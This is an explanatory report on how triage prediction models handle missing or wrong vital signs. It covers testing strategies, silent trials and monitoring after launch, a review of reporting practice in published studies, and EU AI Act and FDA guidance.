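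A test should hide readings in the same pattern in which they go missing in the department that will use the model. Hiding blood pressure equally often at every triage level, for example, would not reproduce the gaps in Albacete. The tester could instead take a complete level II record and hide the readings that were missing for a real level II patient. Hiding several readings together is also useful, since a patient rushed to treatment may lack all of them.

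Copying gaps into complete records cannot reproduce every cause of missing data. When staff tried and failed to get a reading, no complete record shows what it would have been, so the plan also needs real incomplete records. The recorded triage level for those patients may be unreliable, so the test should also use later outcomes, such as emergency surgery or death.

Separate error counts require enough patients in each group. Suppose a model under-triages none of 60 urgent patients whose respiratory rate was not recorded. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true under-triage rate in such patients could still be almost 5%. A small hospital may need years of records, or help from other hospitals, to find 60 such patients.

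To test how the software handles wrong numbers, the tester can reproduce the unit and typing errors described earlier. The software should reject the entry, ask for confirmation or withhold the score. Some of the errors should produce plausible values, because a test with only impossible values would mainly show that the range checks work.

The test with dangerous readings identifies models that ignore vital signs. If a patient's oxygen saturation changes from 97% to 84% and everything else stays the same, the triage level should usually become more urgent. A model that assigns the same level to both records may score well when saturation is hidden, but only because it wasn't using that reading. For language models, testers should also leave out one important reading and record whether the model requests it before giving a level.

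A silent trial reveals problems that tests on past records can't. Research datasets often contain values that arrived too late for triage. For example, the benchmark that removed vital signs used measurements from the whole first hour, while a live model might run two minutes after arrival. The software may also handle missing values differently in live use, as happened with the New York COVID-19 model.

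During the silent trial, the hospital can save the data the model received and compare it with the patient's final record. Suppose 15% of respiratory rates are blank when the model runs, but only 5% are blank by the end of the visit. A test on the finished records would miss two-thirds of the gaps. A silent trial cannot show how nurses would react to the score, so that needs a separate test.

After launch, counting missing values can reveal a change before there are enough patient outcomes to measure accuracy. If a department has 200 arrivals a day and heart rate is usually missing for 4% of them, about eight patients a day will have no recorded heart rate. If gaps occur independently, 17 or more would occur by chance on fewer than one day in 200, so a count that high should prompt a check.

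A sudden fall in the number of missing readings also needs checking. At the same usual rate, a day with none missing would happen by chance about once in 3,500 days. Nurses may have become more thorough, or a software update may have started filling blanks with a normal value before they are counted. The hospital should track each triage level separately, because the overall rate can stay steady while more readings go missing among the sickest patients.

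### What published studies report

Many published studies don't give enough detail for a hospital to judge how a model would handle missing data. *Predictive models in emergency medicine and their missing data strategies* (Arnaud, Elbattah and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 machine-learning studies. Only 15 described their missing data, and 10 did not state how they had handled it. The most common method, used in 30 studies, was to drop patients with missing values, but its use fell from 67% of studies in 2017 to 33% in 2021.

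Poor reporting makes missing data look rarer than it is. Respiratory rate was an input in 56 of the studies, but only 11 reported how much of it was missing. The review divides the missing values reported in those 11 studies by the number of patients in all 56, which gives a rate of 0.61%. In the Dutch emergency departments described earlier, the rate was 19.7%. Arnaud and colleagues acknowledge that their count is probably too low.

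They suggest that imputation by statistical or machine-learning methods is the best strategy, but their figures can't establish this. The average AUROC was 0.88 in the three studies that used only such methods, 0.87 in the 23 that only dropped patients, and 0.89 in the two that only filled in fixed values. The studies predicted different outcomes in different patients, so these averages are weak evidence for comparing the methods.

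The review also shows why reporting the percentage of blank values is not enough. A young person with a twisted ankle usually doesn't need a blood glucose test, but someone who fainted and then twisted an ankle does. If a nurse measures the second patient's glucose and forgets to enter it, the clinician still has the value but the analyst doesn't. If nobody measures it, both lack information they need. A useful report would separate these cases when the records make that possible.

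Arnaud and colleagues recommend that authors use TRIPOD, a checklist for reporting prediction models. Only four of the 72 studies had complied with it. In 2024, Collins, Moons and colleagues replaced the original 22-item version they were referring to with TRIPOD+AI, which has 27 main items and covers machine learning as well as traditional statistics.

TRIPOD+AI asks authors to report the amount of missing data, how they handled it and why they left any data out. It also asks how users should assess and handle poor-quality or unavailable inputs when they put the model into practice. This item is especially relevant to triage, where live software can't drop incomplete records. The checklist covers only reporting, so a paper could meet this item by stating that the software treats every missing reading as normal, even if that is unsafe.

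PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of studies of prediction models. It has separate questions about model development and evaluation. Reviewers consider whether the treatment of missing data could have biased the results, so a study could report its methods fully and still get a poor rating.

### EU and US rules

The European Union's AI Act classes emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. A mistyped pulse and a failed data feed both seem to fit this description. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve resilience, but it sets no maximum error rate for incomplete records and requires no particular test.

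Article 10 requires developers' training, validation and testing data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. In triage, these aims can conflict, because dropping every record with a gap makes a dataset more complete but can make it less representative.

The Act also requires instructions for use that describe foreseeable circumstances in which accuracy could fall. For a triage model, missing vital signs are an obvious example.

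These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, a new law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. Some triage software could fall into both categories, so its developers would need to establish which date applies.

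The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Clinical Decision Support Software* in 2022 and has since revised it. Like other FDA guidance, it is not legally binding. The 2022 version explains when software can avoid regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and need not rely mainly on the software. To help them do so, the FDA recommends telling them about relevant unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. A triage tool that assumed a normal respiratory rate would follow this advice by showing the nurse that nobody had measured it.
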